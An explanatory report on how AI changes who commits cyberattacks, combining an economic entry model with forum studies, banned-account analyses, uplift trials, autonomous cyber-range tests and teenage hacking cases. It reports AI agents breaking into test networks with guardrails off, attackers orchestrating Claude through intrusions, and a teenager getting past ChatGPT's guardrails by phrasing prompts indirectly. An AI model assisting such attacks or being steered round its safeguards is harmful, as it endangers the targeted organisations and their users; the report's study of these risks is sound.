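# How falling skill barriers change who commits AI-enabled cyberattacks and why

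## What would it mean for motivation, not skill, to limit cyberattacks?

Cybercrime covers two kinds of offence. Cyber-dependent crimes are possible only with computers, such as breaking into a network, spreading malware (malicious software), or knocking a website offline by flooding it with traffic (a denial-of-service attack). Cyber-enabled crimes are older offences, especially fraud, that people now commit with the help of computers, often on a much larger scale. Prosecutors in England and Wales use this division, as the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, *Cybercrime*, explains. Cyber-dependent crimes have traditionally required more technical knowledge, and New America's *The Rise of Youth Cybercrime* makes the same point. For example, ransomware, which locks up a victim's files until the victim pays, needs somebody who can program, while a scam email needs a plausible story.

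The *Computer Misuse Act 1990* is the main British law against cyber-dependent crime. It forbids knowingly seeking unauthorised access to a computer, doing so as a step towards a further crime, impairing a computer's operation, and making, supplying or obtaining tools for such attacks. The maximum prison sentence is two years for unauthorised access alone, ten years for impairment, 14 years for causing or risking serious damage, and life for the gravest threats to human welfare or national security.

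The skill barrier to an attack is the knowledge and practice a person needs to carry it out. Such barriers were falling long before AI. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of underground forums, describes the hackers of the 1980s as a tiny population who built their own tools. By the 1990s newcomers were running other people's tools with little idea of how they worked, and sellers later began to offer the attack itself for hire, known as cybercrime-as-a-service. The Crown Prosecution Service now describes most cyber criminals as having relatively low skills and relying on what they can buy. AI systems that write code and operate hacking tools continue this trend, though researchers disagree about how much they have lowered the barrier so far. In July 2026, IBTimes UK's *How a 15-Year-Old Used ChatGPT to Wipe 46,812 Accounts* reported that a teenager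 in Japan had allegedly used ChatGPT to build software for an attack on the anime company Bandai Namco Filmworks.

If cyberattacks keep getting easier and most people still don't commit them, something other than skill must be holding people back. The obvious explanation is that most people don't want to commit them. We must state this hypothesis more precisely before we can test it against evidence.

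### Capability, intent and binding constraints

Security analysts usually think of a threat as capability plus intent. *Sourcing a threat assessment*, the Government Security Group's guidance for teams that run British government services, calls for rating each possible attacker and describing their motivation (such as money or a cause), intent (such as getting at certain data) and capability (such as writing malware). The UK Ministry of Defence's *Cyber Primer* defines the level of threat as the sum of capability, intent and opportunity. Routine activity theory, from criminology, also includes opportunity, holding that a crime needs a likely offender, a suitable target and the absence of a capable guardian.

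Threat is better described as a product of the three factors than as a "sum". In a literal sum, a brilliant programmer who wishes nobody any harm would still count as a sizable threat, whereas a product is zero if any factor is zero. A product also better fits the *Primer*'s own remark that a capability may exist with no intent to use it. The *Primer* ranks intent as the most critical factor, but notes that analysts may have to infer it from what an adversary does. That works reasonably well for a hostile state with a record of past operations, but a 15-year-old who has never attacked anything has no such record.

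A binding constraint is the factor that currently limits the number of attacks, so easing it raises the number while easing other constraints does not. If motivation is the binding constraint on cyberattacks, giving everyone a better hacking tool should barely change the number of attacks, but making attacks more rewarding or less frightening should increase it. This can be true even if attackers are only weakly motivated.

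### A simple model of who attacks

The economist Gary Becker supplied the usual starting point. For Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a person commits an offence if its expected utility is greater than what they could get by spending their time and resources on something else. He writes the expected utility of an offence as

*p* × *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*Y*)

where *p* is the chance of conviction, *f* the punishment in money terms, *Y* the income from the offence and *U* the value the person puts on that income. Becker counts income as "monetary plus psychic", so the fun of breaking into something, or the admiration of friends, belongs in *Y* along with any cash. For somebody indifferent to risk, the whole expression reduces to *Y* − *pf*: the gain minus the punishment multiplied by its likelihood.

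A model of entry into cybercrime needs two further pieces. A person attacks if they are able to, and if

*B* > *E* + *P* + *M*

*B* is the expected benefit, *E* the effort (including whatever else the person would have done with the time), *P* the expected punishment and *M* the moral discomfort. Becker has no separate term for discomfort. He includes a person's "willingness to commit an illegal act" in a catch-all variable, along with factors such as the income they could earn legally. A separate term is useful because the police can raise *P* by making more arrests, while *M* depends on what people believe about right and wrong and on the excuses available to them. Ability is a separate condition because most people can't produce a working attack at short notice, however much they want to.

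A person is "willing" if the inequality holds for them, and "able" if they could carry out the attack with the tools they have. The following example uses only invented numbers, chosen to make the arithmetic easy. It starts with 1,000,000 young people, of whom 2% are willing.

| Invented scenario | Willing | Share of the willing who are able | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 20,000 | 5% | 1,000 |
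| With AI | 20,000 | 80% | 16,000 |
| With AI so good that everyone is able | 20,000 | 100% | 20,000 |
| Before AI, if half of the willing could already attack | 20,000 | 50% | 10,000 |
| With AI, if ease also raises willingness to 3% | 30,000 | 80% | 24,000 |

Between the first two rows, AI multiplies the number of attackers by sixteen, to 16,000. Better tools could then add at most 4,000 more, an increase of a quarter, because the able share cannot go above 100%. The willing share is only 2%, so it could still rise a great deal.

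AI cuts the number of willing people stopped only by lack of skill from 19,000 to 4,000. If unwilling people are as likely to be able to attack as willing people, both before and after AI, the number who could attack but choose not to rises from 49,000 to 784,000. Limiting attacks then depends largely on those people remaining unwilling.

Motivation also mattered before AI, which the phrase "binding constraint" can hide. Doubling the willing share would have doubled the number of attackers then, just as doubling the able share would. So in this model skill was never strictly the binding constraint, and after AI motivation is only approximately so. One extra percentage point of willingness adds 500 attackers before AI and 8,000 after it. By the same arithmetic, a programme that talks one young person in a hundred out of being willing to attack would prevent sixteen times as many people from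 attacking as it did before AI.

The sixteenfold jump depends on the assumption that only one willing person in twenty could attack beforehand. There is good reason to doubt this, because people who want to break into things look for tutorials, buy tools and ask for help. Skill could therefore be far more common among them than in the general population. If half of them could already attack, AI would raise the number of people both willing and able to attack by 60%, from 10,000 to 16,000. That is serious but much smaller than a sixteenfold rise, and a survey of young people's general computing ability would not show which to expect.

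So far the willing share has stayed fixed while the tools improved, but that will change, because AI both makes people able to attack and reduces *E*, the effort an attack takes. For example, a teenager might get a benefit of 10 from an attack that involves an effort of 12, an expected punishment of 2 and a moral discomfort of 3. Those add up to 17, more than the benefit, so the teenager doesn't attack. If a chatbot reduces the effort to 1, the total falls to 6 and the teenager attacks, although their desires and moral discomfort haven't changed. Becker makes the general point that some people become criminals because their benefits and costs differ from other people's, not because their basic motivation does.

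If enough people are in that position to raise the willing share from 2% to 3%, the number of attackers reaches 24,000. Of the 23,000 new attackers, 15,000 had wanted to attack all along but lacked the means, and the other 8,000 had never wanted to enough. Under the model, those 8,000 should be easier to deter. Someone with the half-hearted teenager's fears and scruples who was willing even at the old level of effort must have expected a benefit of more than 17. Once the drawbacks drop to 6, that person has a margin of over 11. The teenager has a margin of 4, which a moderately higher chance of arrest could wipe out.

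Motivation can thus become the limit on attacks, in the sense that changing it would change the total, even as each person needs less of it to attack. The model does not show how many people fall between the old motivation threshold and the new one, since Becker uses population averages for simplicity and an average does not capture how many are near the threshold.

Making attacks easier might also discourage some people. Hughes and colleagues describe a hacker subculture in which technical skill earns social standing. An attack that anyone can order from a chatbot may not earn that standing, in which case *B* falls along with *E*.

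### The rival hypotheses

Skill may still be what limits cyberattacks. In *AI Empowers Novices to Launch Cyberattacks*, a news article in Communications of the ACM, security specialists agree that novices gain the most from AI because they start from nothing. But they say novices still lack precision, knowledge of the target organisation and, for the more demanding tools, computing power. Ersin Uzun of the Rochester Institute of Technology says, for example, that attacking an industrial control system takes deep knowledge of that particular plant. Several of the other people quoted work for companies that sell security or software services, and claims about what AI cannot do go out of date quickly. Still, if skill is what holds people back, each markedly better model should bring in another wave of attackers.

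If motivation is the limit, the number of attackers should jump once and then level off even as the models keep improving. After that, it should change with what people gain, fear and feel ashamed of. Individual cases are weak evidence because the same case can support different rows of the table. The Japanese teenager might have wanted to attack a company for years but lacked the means, might never have bothered if it had taken a year of study, or might have managed it without AI, using a script from a forum.

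The third possibility is that criminal groups control who gets in. New America argues that the "binding constraint" shifts from technical competence to social endorsement as recruits move from open platforms to invitation-only forums. A recruiter meets a young person on a gaming or chat platform, shares a script or link, and sets small tasks to see whether they respond. The recruiter then brings them into a semi-private group, where progress depends on who will vouch for them. This account is based on watching forums and talking to people aged 18 to 30, so it is better evidence that the route exists than that most attackers take it. It is also unclear whether the group limits attacks by controlling access or by offering company, since Hughes and colleagues find that newcomers value the community as much as the knowledge they gain. If the group controls access, a loner with a capable AI model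 must find a way around it or get nowhere. But if newcomers join for the company, that company is part of the benefit *B*, and the third hypothesis becomes a version of the second.

Finally, the limit may come after the break-in, when criminals have to turn stolen data into money without getting caught. This step, known as cashing out, takes different work from hacking. Hughes and colleagues name the "boring" logistics of administration, cashing out and customer management as a key barrier to scale for many criminal businesses, and consider coding a fairly marginal skill by comparison. On this view, easier hacking should produce many more intrusions but not much more profit. The argument barely applies to someone who wants to wipe a company's accounts to see if they can, because that person has nothing to cash out.

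These hypotheses concern more than one quantity. Hughes and colleagues use a distinction from earlier work on criminal start-ups between barriers to entry, which newcomers must overcome before starting, and bottlenecks, which stop existing operations from growing. The entry model concerns the number of people who try an attack. Cashing out could be the tightest bottleneck in organised cybercrime while the number of teenagers who try an attack still rises sixteenfold, and neither would establish how much harm results. The limit may also differ by crime, since a pupil can knock the school's website offline without the trusted partners and the way to collect payment that a ransomware crew needs.

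## How far has AI lowered the skill that an attacker needs?

The invented example above depended on what share of the people willing to attack could do so before AI, and what share can now. Nobody has measured either one. The closest evidence comes from two large 2026 studies that seem to contradict each other. Hughes and colleagues read what members of cybercrime forums wrote about AI and concluded that it had done little for novices. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed accounts that Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, had banned for malicious hacking. They concluded that the account holders were doing more dangerous things without having become more skilled.

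The tools also changed during this research. In 2025, novices typically asked a chatbot for help and then did the hacking themselves. By spring 2026, they could hand the whole job to an agent, an AI system that runs commands, reads the results and decides what to try next.

### What forum members got out of AI

Hughes and colleagues searched CrimeBB, an archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, for words such as "GPT" and "Claude". They kept 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and 10 December 2025, and read 3,202 of them closely. An AI model picked most of these, and the team picked the rest at random or by topic. The model marked only 106 threads as accounts of somebody overcoming a barrier, but that count is unreliable. The model got its categories wrong so often that the team refused to use them.

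Up to the end of 2025, the team found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new vulnerability or to meaningfully improve the working part of a piece of malware. Chatbots advertised for crime, such as WormGPT, attracted excited speculation and many requests for free access, but hardly any reports of a novice building something that worked. The self-described developers of one much-publicised product eventually conceded that it contained little new. When one member posted an AI-assisted recipe for hiding malware, another replied that malware like this would make a security analyst's job much easier.

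People who could already program benefited mostly by saving time on ordinary code, often for a day job or a hobby. Several said that you need to know roughly how code works, because otherwise you can't tell which part has broken or even ask the chatbot to fix it.

This is partly because many common attacks already took little skill. Novices could download scripts that worked. AI could teach programming very well without increasing the number of people who can knock a website offline, because doing that never required them to program. For simple attacks, the realistic row of the invented table is therefore probably the one in which half of the people willing to attack could do so before AI.

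The team later extended its collection to 10 July 2026 and read a further sample of 575 threads. From January, many forum members started using Claude for "vibe coding", which means describing a program in plain language and letting the AI write it. The legitimate software industry was doing the same. Newcomers complained that they still couldn't get anything useful out of it, and others announced finished projects but then couldn't make money from them. Hughes and colleagues conclude that only people with existing skills used these tools effectively.

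An AI model picked 548 of the 575 threads in this later sample, and the team had warned that threads chosen this way over-represent long discussions of vibe coding. The sample is therefore weak evidence of how common vibe coding has become, although mentions of Claude across the whole collection also rose rapidly in early 2026. The newcomers' complaints are harder to dismiss, because the sample leans towards the people trying hardest to make AI write their code.

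Much of the argument that AI has given novices little real ability rests on an absence of evidence. Hughes and colleagues reason that if novices were gaining such ability, someone would be selling it to them or writing guides, as has happened with every earlier tool. This seems right for forum members, who talk openly about other crimes, including using AI for spam websites, social media bots and romance scams. The argument is much weaker for people who never join a forum.

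A second forum study found a similar gap between talk and use. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) studied nine communities on Dread, a dark-web forum reachable only through anonymity software. They sorted the communities into six stages of a fraud, from acquiring technical tools to laundering the proceeds. They searched 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from February 2018 to January 2026 for 32 AI-related expressions. Only 1,102 (0.30%) matched, even though the monthly rate of matches had risen roughly twentyfold since ChatGPT's release.

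The hacking community accounted for 62% of the matches, while the bank-fraud community had three matches and the money-laundering community had five. Those last two communities are small, but they would have had about 180 matches between them if their members had mentioned AI as often as the hackers did. Sundriyal and colleagues take their results as a reason to temper the strongest claims that AI "democratises" cybercrime.

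A word search finds only what people mention, and a fraudster who drafts letters with ChatGPT has no particular reason to mention it. Dread's fraud communities also mainly discuss cyber-enabled crime, so their posts are better evidence about cashing out than about breaking in. Posts about laundering drew more replies than posts about any other stage. Sundriyal and colleagues suggest this may be because laundering is complicated and different every time, which would support the idea that the bottleneck comes after the break-in. They also allow that the replies may just come from a small community whose members answer each other.

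### Why newcomers still want other people

Hughes and colleagues found that chatbots had mostly not replaced forums as a place for beginners to learn, even though a chatbot will answer questions at any hour without sneering, because newcomers also came to the forum for company. Members resented posts that an AI had written. One pointed out that there were plenty of websites for talking to a chatbot and that people came to the forum for human interaction.

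The researchers thought even the long forum threads about criminal chatbots seemed like a shared pastime. They compare these discussions to other things beginners do to feel like hackers, such as installing a specialist operating system or buying trivial criminal services. These activities bind the group together but contribute little to actual crime. If people come to forums for these shared activities, an AI that teaches hacking replaces only part of what a forum offers.

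Forum data covers only people who chose to join a forum. A teenager who is content to learn from a chatbot alone does not appear in the CrimeBB archive. Forum members complain of falling traffic and an ageing membership, and Hughes and colleagues accept that some communities may have moved to Discord, Telegram and YouTube. Their finding is good evidence that AI has not replaced the company of other people for those who stayed on the forums, but no forum archive can show how many newcomers now manage without that company.

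### What the banned accounts show

Guru and colleagues instead studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing ones for which they had enough detail. They used MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, to classify what each person had done with Claude. They also gave each account a risk score out of 100 based on the person, the model's contribution and the possible impact.

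The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves, but the mix changed. Building malware and other tools became 12% less common, while looking up user accounts on a compromised system became 8.9% more common and automated theft of data 6.2% more common. Attackers do the last two after breaking in, and Guru and colleagues saw more people of low and medium skill using Claude for such live operations.

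Better detection may explain part of the rise, as Anthropic acknowledges. The ratio of riskier accounts to low-risk ones rose from about 0.5 to about 1.28 within a year. For detection to explain all of that rise, with no change in the underlying population, Anthropic would have had to become about two and a half times better at catching riskier accounts, relative to low-risk ones. That would be a big improvement, but a conceivable one for a company that keeps revising its detectors. It seems more likely that both detection and behaviour changed, in unknown proportions.

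Guru and colleagues rated each person's technical sophistication as part of the risk score. The most direct evidence on the skill barrier is that this rating correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (*r* = 0.28), with differences in assessed skill accounting for roughly 8% of the variation. If dangerous work still required a skilled person, the correlation would probably be much stronger.

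However, the way accounts enter the sample could by itself weaken the correlation between skill and risk. If Anthropic notices an account only when its owner is plainly skilled or doing something alarming, the data leave out unskilled people who do nothing alarming, and including them would strengthen the correlation. The score also measures how worrying a case looks. Guru and colleagues state that it does not predict whether an attack would succeed, so someone could ask for help with every step of a serious break-in, score highly and still fail.

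Using sixteen techniques is also less impressive than it sounds. Guru and colleagues remark that five years ago such breadth might have suggested a well-resourced, mature operation. But several of their low-risk accounts used more than 30, while the group behind an international spying campaign used 30 and received the maximum score of 100. The spies stood out because they had built software around Claude that let it carry out long stretches of an attack by itself. Guru and colleagues call this "orchestration" and contrast it with technical skill. It is surely a technical skill too, though ready-made agents may soon make it unnecessary.

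Most of the banned users had not got that far. About 69% used Claude to develop tools, mainly malware, and only 54 of the 832 used it for lateral movement, or getting from one compromised machine to others on the same network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. The data does show a shift towards live operations, but from a low base.

### Novices in controlled experiments

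Experiments don't depend on who posts or who gets caught, because the researchers decide who has AI. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, commissioned the research institute RAND to run an experiment to measure uplift, the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from an AI system. For *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave 157 people a set of hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half had no AI.

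The measured uplift from AI was generally too small to distinguish from chance, and almost nobody completed the harder attack chains with or without it. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with a technical background. This may mean that novices gain more, but the numbers of people are small. If novices made up half of the participants, 18 points would be about seven people.

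The uplift was strongest on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave beginners some combination of basic skills and motivation to keep going. A novice who would once have given up at the first unfamiliar command may now get far enough to become interested. In the entry model, AI would then reduce the effort *E*, and perhaps raise the expected benefit *B*, before the person was able to finish an attack, so skill and motivation are harder to separate than the model assumes.

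A hacking competition gave nearly the opposite result about who gains from AI. The training company Hack The Box ran a capture-the-flag contest, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find a hidden piece of text. The contest lasted 72 hours and had 36 challenges at four levels of difficulty, and people supervised the AI agents, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that elite teams with AI completed up to 4.1 times as many tasks, while less-skilled teams had weaker results.

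Those teams weren't randomly assigned, so the 120 that entered with AI may have differed in other ways from the 958 that entered without it. The RAND trial therefore deserves more weight. But both results could be true. A chatbot may help a beginner through an easy first step, while an expert is better at directing an agent through a hard problem and noticing when it has gone wrong.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) follows a learner with no experience of penetration testing (attacking systems with permission to find their weaknesses) who worked with an AI agent on capture-the-flag tasks. It reports signs that the agent sped up the learner's strategy compared with people who had attempted a national competition. The result is encouraging for teachers, but the case is too small to show how a typical novice would perform.

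Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, tested Claude Code on the same RAND challenges, using Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. Claude Code is an agent that anyone can install. The earlier human participants had eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and a person had to step in only when a process got stuck.

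This is the best evidence that the skill barrier has fallen, since the tasks stayed the same and only the tool changed. It also suggests why chatbots had helped so little. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a similar pattern in biology, where models working alone often beat the novices who were using them. A beginner using a chatbot has to decide what to ask and what to do with the answer, so the beginner's lack of skill limits the results, whereas an agent makes most of those decisions itself.

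Still, no novice took part in the second RAND study. The researchers who typed the simple prompts knew the challenges and knew that each target was vulnerable. A novice would have to choose a target, find out whether it is vulnerable and recognise when the agent is wasting time. Sperisen and colleagues say that some non-technical people may still find Claude Code daunting to install, although a chatbot can help with that. These obstacles are real but far smaller than learning to hack.

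### What models can do alone

In February 2026, *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* still cited the difficulty of fully automating security work as a reason to study people and AI working together. Progress since then has been very fast. AISI measures it by having models attack simulated company networks, called cyber ranges. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company.

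AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder range, with stronger security controls and no planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it without human help in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did the same in 11 runs, and an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

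The conditions favored the models. AISI had switched off their cyber guardrails, the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing, so money is not much of a barrier either.

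These tests probably differ most from a real company in having no security team. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not successfully attack fully hardened targets. In Irregular's tests of individual skills, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 100% of attempts at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its evasion score rose only from 51% to 52%. If models are improving much faster at getting in than at staying hidden, tests without defenders will overstate what an unskilled attacker could do to an organisation that watches for intrusions, though many organisations do not.

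The public also gets a more restricted model than the one AISI tested. OpenAI gives vetted security professionals a special version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which answered 95% of requests for advanced security work in testing, while the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5%, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). A determined person may get more requests answered. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that on tests designed to get past the guardrails, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of disallowed requests and Astra refused 91.5%. Astra, the newer model, is therefore both more capable and harder to misuse, and it isn't obvious which change matters more to a novice.

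### Why the sources disagree

Each source observes only some of the people who might attack, at a particular time.

| Source | Period | Observes | Probably misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | November 2022 to July 2026 | People who post on open forums | Loners and closed groups |
| Sundriyal and colleagues | February 2018 to January 2026 | Talk of AI in fraud communities | People who use AI without mentioning it |
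| Guru and colleagues | March 2025 to March 2026 | People Anthropic caught misusing Claude | People it didn't catch, and users of other models |
| Aguirre and colleagues | September 2025 to January 2026 | Participants with 2025 chatbots | Anyone with a 2026 agent |
| Sperisen and colleagues | Up to April 2026 | An agent with simple prompts | Real novices and active defenders |
| AISI | Published December 2026 | Models alone, without guardrails | Users of the public versions |

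The two main studies differ on malware, but their sources made that difference almost inevitable. Hughes and colleagues found that forum members overwhelmingly used AI for generic code, whereas 560 of the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned had used it to develop malware. Anthropic has little reason to ban someone for writing a generic script, even if the script ends up on a scam website, and people whose AI-written malware works have little reason to describe it on an open forum. Both sets of results would therefore look much as they do even if the same people were writing both generic code and malware.

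Hughes and colleagues warn that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major phenomenon, and that AI companies generally don't publish the data behind their reports. Anthropic's figures warrant caution because outsiders can't check them. But Anthropic can see what people asked its model to do, while researchers who study forums have to infer this from boasts and complaints.

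Much of the remaining disagreement arises because the evidence comes from different periods. The RAND trial and most of the forum evidence date from the chatbot period, and both indicate that novices gained little then. The Dread data ends in January 2026, just as agents were spreading. None of these sources is good evidence of what a novice can do in December 2026.

Dates explain only part of the difference. In the first half of 2026, newcomers on the forums were still complaining that AI produced nothing useful without expertise, while RAND's researchers were solving hard challenges with prompts that contained no expertise. Guardrails may explain some of this, since half of the people with AI in the earlier RAND trial had met refusals. The newcomers may also have needed more time to learn what the new tools could do.

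The nature of the task probably matters more. A capture-the-flag challenge has a definite end, and the agent can check whether it has succeeded. Many of the disappointed forum members wanted something that would earn money, which requires software that keeps working for months, paying customers and somebody who can repair the software when it breaks. An agent that can break into a badly protected network in an afternoon does not provide all of these.

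If this is right, AI has lowered the skill barrier most for a single break-in against a poorly defended target, and least for running a criminal business. For that kind of break-in, the jump from the first row of the invented table to the second is now plausible. This most affects people who want to break into something once, for the thrill or to impress their friends, rather than make a living from it.

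## Who started attacking when tools made it easier?

Before generative AI, unskilled people could already run scripts that others had written, and from around 2010 anyone with a few pounds could hire a booter, a website that launches denial-of-service attacks for its customers. The people who used those tools are a rough guide to who might use AI for attacks. Police and security companies have since documented a small number of AI-enabled attacks. Most of these are still accusations, and none of the reports on the 2025 and 2026 cases below describes a conviction.

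### Borrowed scripts

In February 2000 Michael Calce, a 15-year-old from Montreal, knocked Yahoo, eBay, CNN and Amazon offline, largely with tools that other hackers had written. He wanted to raise his group's standing among its rivals. In 2001 a youth court sentenced him to eight months of open custody.

In 2015 another teenager used a ready-made scanning tool to find a security hole in the website of the British telecoms company TalkTalk. Other attackers exploited it and obtained the personal details of nearly 157,000 customers. The boy, who was 17 when he appeared at Norwich Youth Court, told the magistrates he had been showing off to his mates. He received a 12-month rehabilitation order.

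The year before, South Korean police had arrested a 20-year-old student on suspicion of hacking 104 websites in 24 countries. He too wanted to show off, according to *KR* (Dissent, 2014), a DataBreaches.Net post relaying a Korean news report. He allegedly collected 280,000 pieces of information from shopping sites, universities and hospitals in about ten months, and published 13,000 of them.

The attackers in all three cases wanted other people to notice what they had done, and none of them seems to have been after money. However, three well-known cases are not a representative sample.

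### Booters and their customers

A script user still had to find the script, get it running and have enough computers to attack from. A booter handles all of that. The customer opens an account, pays, types in the victim's internet address and chooses how long the attack lasts. Many customers wanted to disconnect an opponent from an online game, which takes only a few minutes of traffic aimed at one home connection.

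Adam Mudd, from Hertfordshire, was 16 when he created a booter called Titanium Stresser. The Old Bailey heard that more than 112,000 registered users had launched over 1.7 million attacks with it, on targets that included RuneScape, Minecraft and Xbox Live. Mudd took in about £386,000. On average, each user launched roughly 15 attacks and paid £3.45, or 23 pence an attack. The prosecution accepted that he had cared more about status than money, and he lived modestly at home. He also used the service himself, including against his college, which he thought had ignored his report of a mugging. In 2017, a judge sentenced him to two years' detention.

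Mudd resembles the operators described in Alice Hutchings and Richard Clayton's *Exploring the Provision of Online Booter Services* (2016), which drew on operators' own accounts. They were young men who saw booters as easy money and had learned the trade in online communities, where they also advertised. Operators who agree to talk to researchers may be unusual, and they have reasons to play down what they do. But claiming to be young would not make them look more respectable, and criminal cases like Mudd's also involve young operators.

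Booters therefore brought in two groups. A few operators, who needed some skill, ran the services for money. Their customers were far more numerous, needed no skill, and mostly wanted to settle trivial disputes. These customers resemble the half-hearted teenager in the entry model, who expects little benefit from an attack but will launch one once it takes almost no effort. Becoming an operator was more like starting a small business.

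Even so, most people who play online games never hired a booter. Hackread reports that in April 2026 a police operation led by Europol, the EU's police agency, identified and warned 75,000 users of such services. The total number of customers over the years must be much higher, since Mudd's site alone had more registered users than that. But hundreds of millions of people play games online, and nearly all of them could have afforded 23 pence. This is some of the best evidence that motivation can limit attacks once skill no longer does. It isn't conclusive, because many players have never heard of booters and others may have tried one and found it didn't work.

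### The dull work behind the services

Selling attacks to people without skill created jobs, but most were bad. *Cybercrime Is (Often) Boring* (2020), by Collier, Clayton, Hutchings and Thomas, used interviews and posts from underground forums to study the people who keep criminal services running. These workers spent much of their day maintaining servers, answering customers' complaints and replacing whatever broke. The work resembled legitimate system administration, with modest pay and the added risk of arrest.

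One former booter operator said that he lost all motivation after almost a year and left. Setting up the site had been easy, he said, but supplying it with attack power meant sitting in front of a screen for hours, scanning and filtering lists of machines. The researchers argue that this boredom clashes with the excitement that attracts people to cybercrime, and drives them out.

In the entry model, *E*, the effort of an attack, therefore combines the customer's effort with the operator's. A booter reduced the customer's effort to almost nothing by moving the work to an operator, who had to do it every day. AI could do some of that daily work. This might keep bored operators in business longer, which would increase the number of attacks without any newcomer learning to hack. It might also make running a service possible for a teenager who would never have put up with the chores.

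### Japanese teenagers and ChatGPT

Japan's early AI cases have come from one police force, Tokyo's Metropolitan Police Department. In May 2024 it arrested an unemployed 25-year-old for allegedly making a computer virus with generative AI. *Japan Man Arrested for Creating Virus Using Generative AI Systems* (Dissent, 2024) reports that he thought he could do anything if he asked AI. He sounds like the novice people worry about, unlike most of the teenagers arrested since then.

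In the first of these cases, The Japan Times (2025) reported in February 2025 that three boys, aged 14, 15 and 16, had been arrested. Police suspect them of logging in to the phone company Rakuten Mobile under other people's names and taking out at least 2,500 phone lines in about six months. With help from ChatGPT, the eldest led the development of a program that did this automatically. The boys allegedly sold the lines for about ¥7.5 million in cryptocurrency, or ¥3,000 per line, and spent the proceeds at online casinos and on game consoles. One said he had wanted attention on social media for carrying out a sophisticated scheme.

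ChatGPT saved the boys some programming, but they still relied on the older market in criminal services for the passwords they needed, which came from a seller on the messaging app Telegram. Police found about 3.3 billion sets of logins on the boys' computers.

In December 2025 the same force arrested a 17-year-old from Osaka over an attack on the operator of Kaikatsu Club, a chain of internet cafes. Jiji Press' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025) reports that he obtained about 7.25 million sets of membership information with a program made using ChatGPT. Police think he got past ChatGPT's guardrails by avoiding direct mention of cyberattacks in his prompts. He had learned to program in elementary school and had won an award in a cybersecurity competition. He admitted the charges and told investigators that finding vulnerabilities was fun. He also announced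 the attack in advance and reported its success live on social media, which suggests that fun was not his only motive.

He then seems to have shared the program in a group chat. In July 2026 police arrested an 18-year-old who had allegedly used it to send more than 7.24 million fraudulent commands to the company's server. The 18-year-old denies parts of the allegations. According to Jiji Press' *18-Year-Old Arrested over Cyberattack on Internet Cafe Operator* (2026), he had taught himself to program from about the third grade and once finished third in a security competition. So a skilled person may still use a ready-made tool, and using one is poor evidence that someone couldn't have built it.

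The authorities also believe that a sixth-grader, about 12 years old at the time, may have taken part. If he did, AI helped him only indirectly, because an older boy had already turned its output into a working program. The Rakuten program was passed on in the same way. According to The Star's *Online clandestine crimes spreading among Japanese children* (2025), another teenager received it and allegedly used it for unauthorised access, spending the money on the activities of a group that defamed people online. Once a skilled teenager has written a program with AI, it spreads among friends much as scripts did twenty years ago.

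Tokyo police arrested a 15-year-old in July 2026 on suspicion of cancelling 46,812 accounts on the anime streaming service Bandai Channel. *Japanese boy arrested for booting users off streaming service* (2026), a Jiji Press report carried by Tuoi Tre News, states that he had been programming since about the fourth grade and found the vulnerability himself by analysing the company's data traffic. The cancellations took 3 hours and 46 minutes, an average of about 207 a minute. When the company blocked him, he continued by changing his internet address about 30 times.

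The boy told police that he had written the code for cancelling accounts himself. It ran slowly, so he asked ChatGPT and finished it in another programming language, according to Hiru News, which reprinted an Asahi Shimbun report. He may have exaggerated his own share, since Jiji reported only that he made the program with ChatGPT, but nobody disputes that he found the hole. He probably could have attacked the company without AI, though more slowly and perhaps with fewer accounts cancelled before anyone noticed. He said he held no grudge against the company and did it because there were many accounts he could log into.

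### One attacker before and after AI

South Korea's best-known case was first described as an example of AI turning an amateur into a hacker. In October 2026, police in Seoul announced that they had caught a ring of seven people suspected of stealing 8.2 million pieces of data from about 90 organisations. The police said AI was lowering the barrier to entry, and early descriptions of the 32-year-old alleged ringleader stressed that he had no IT degree.

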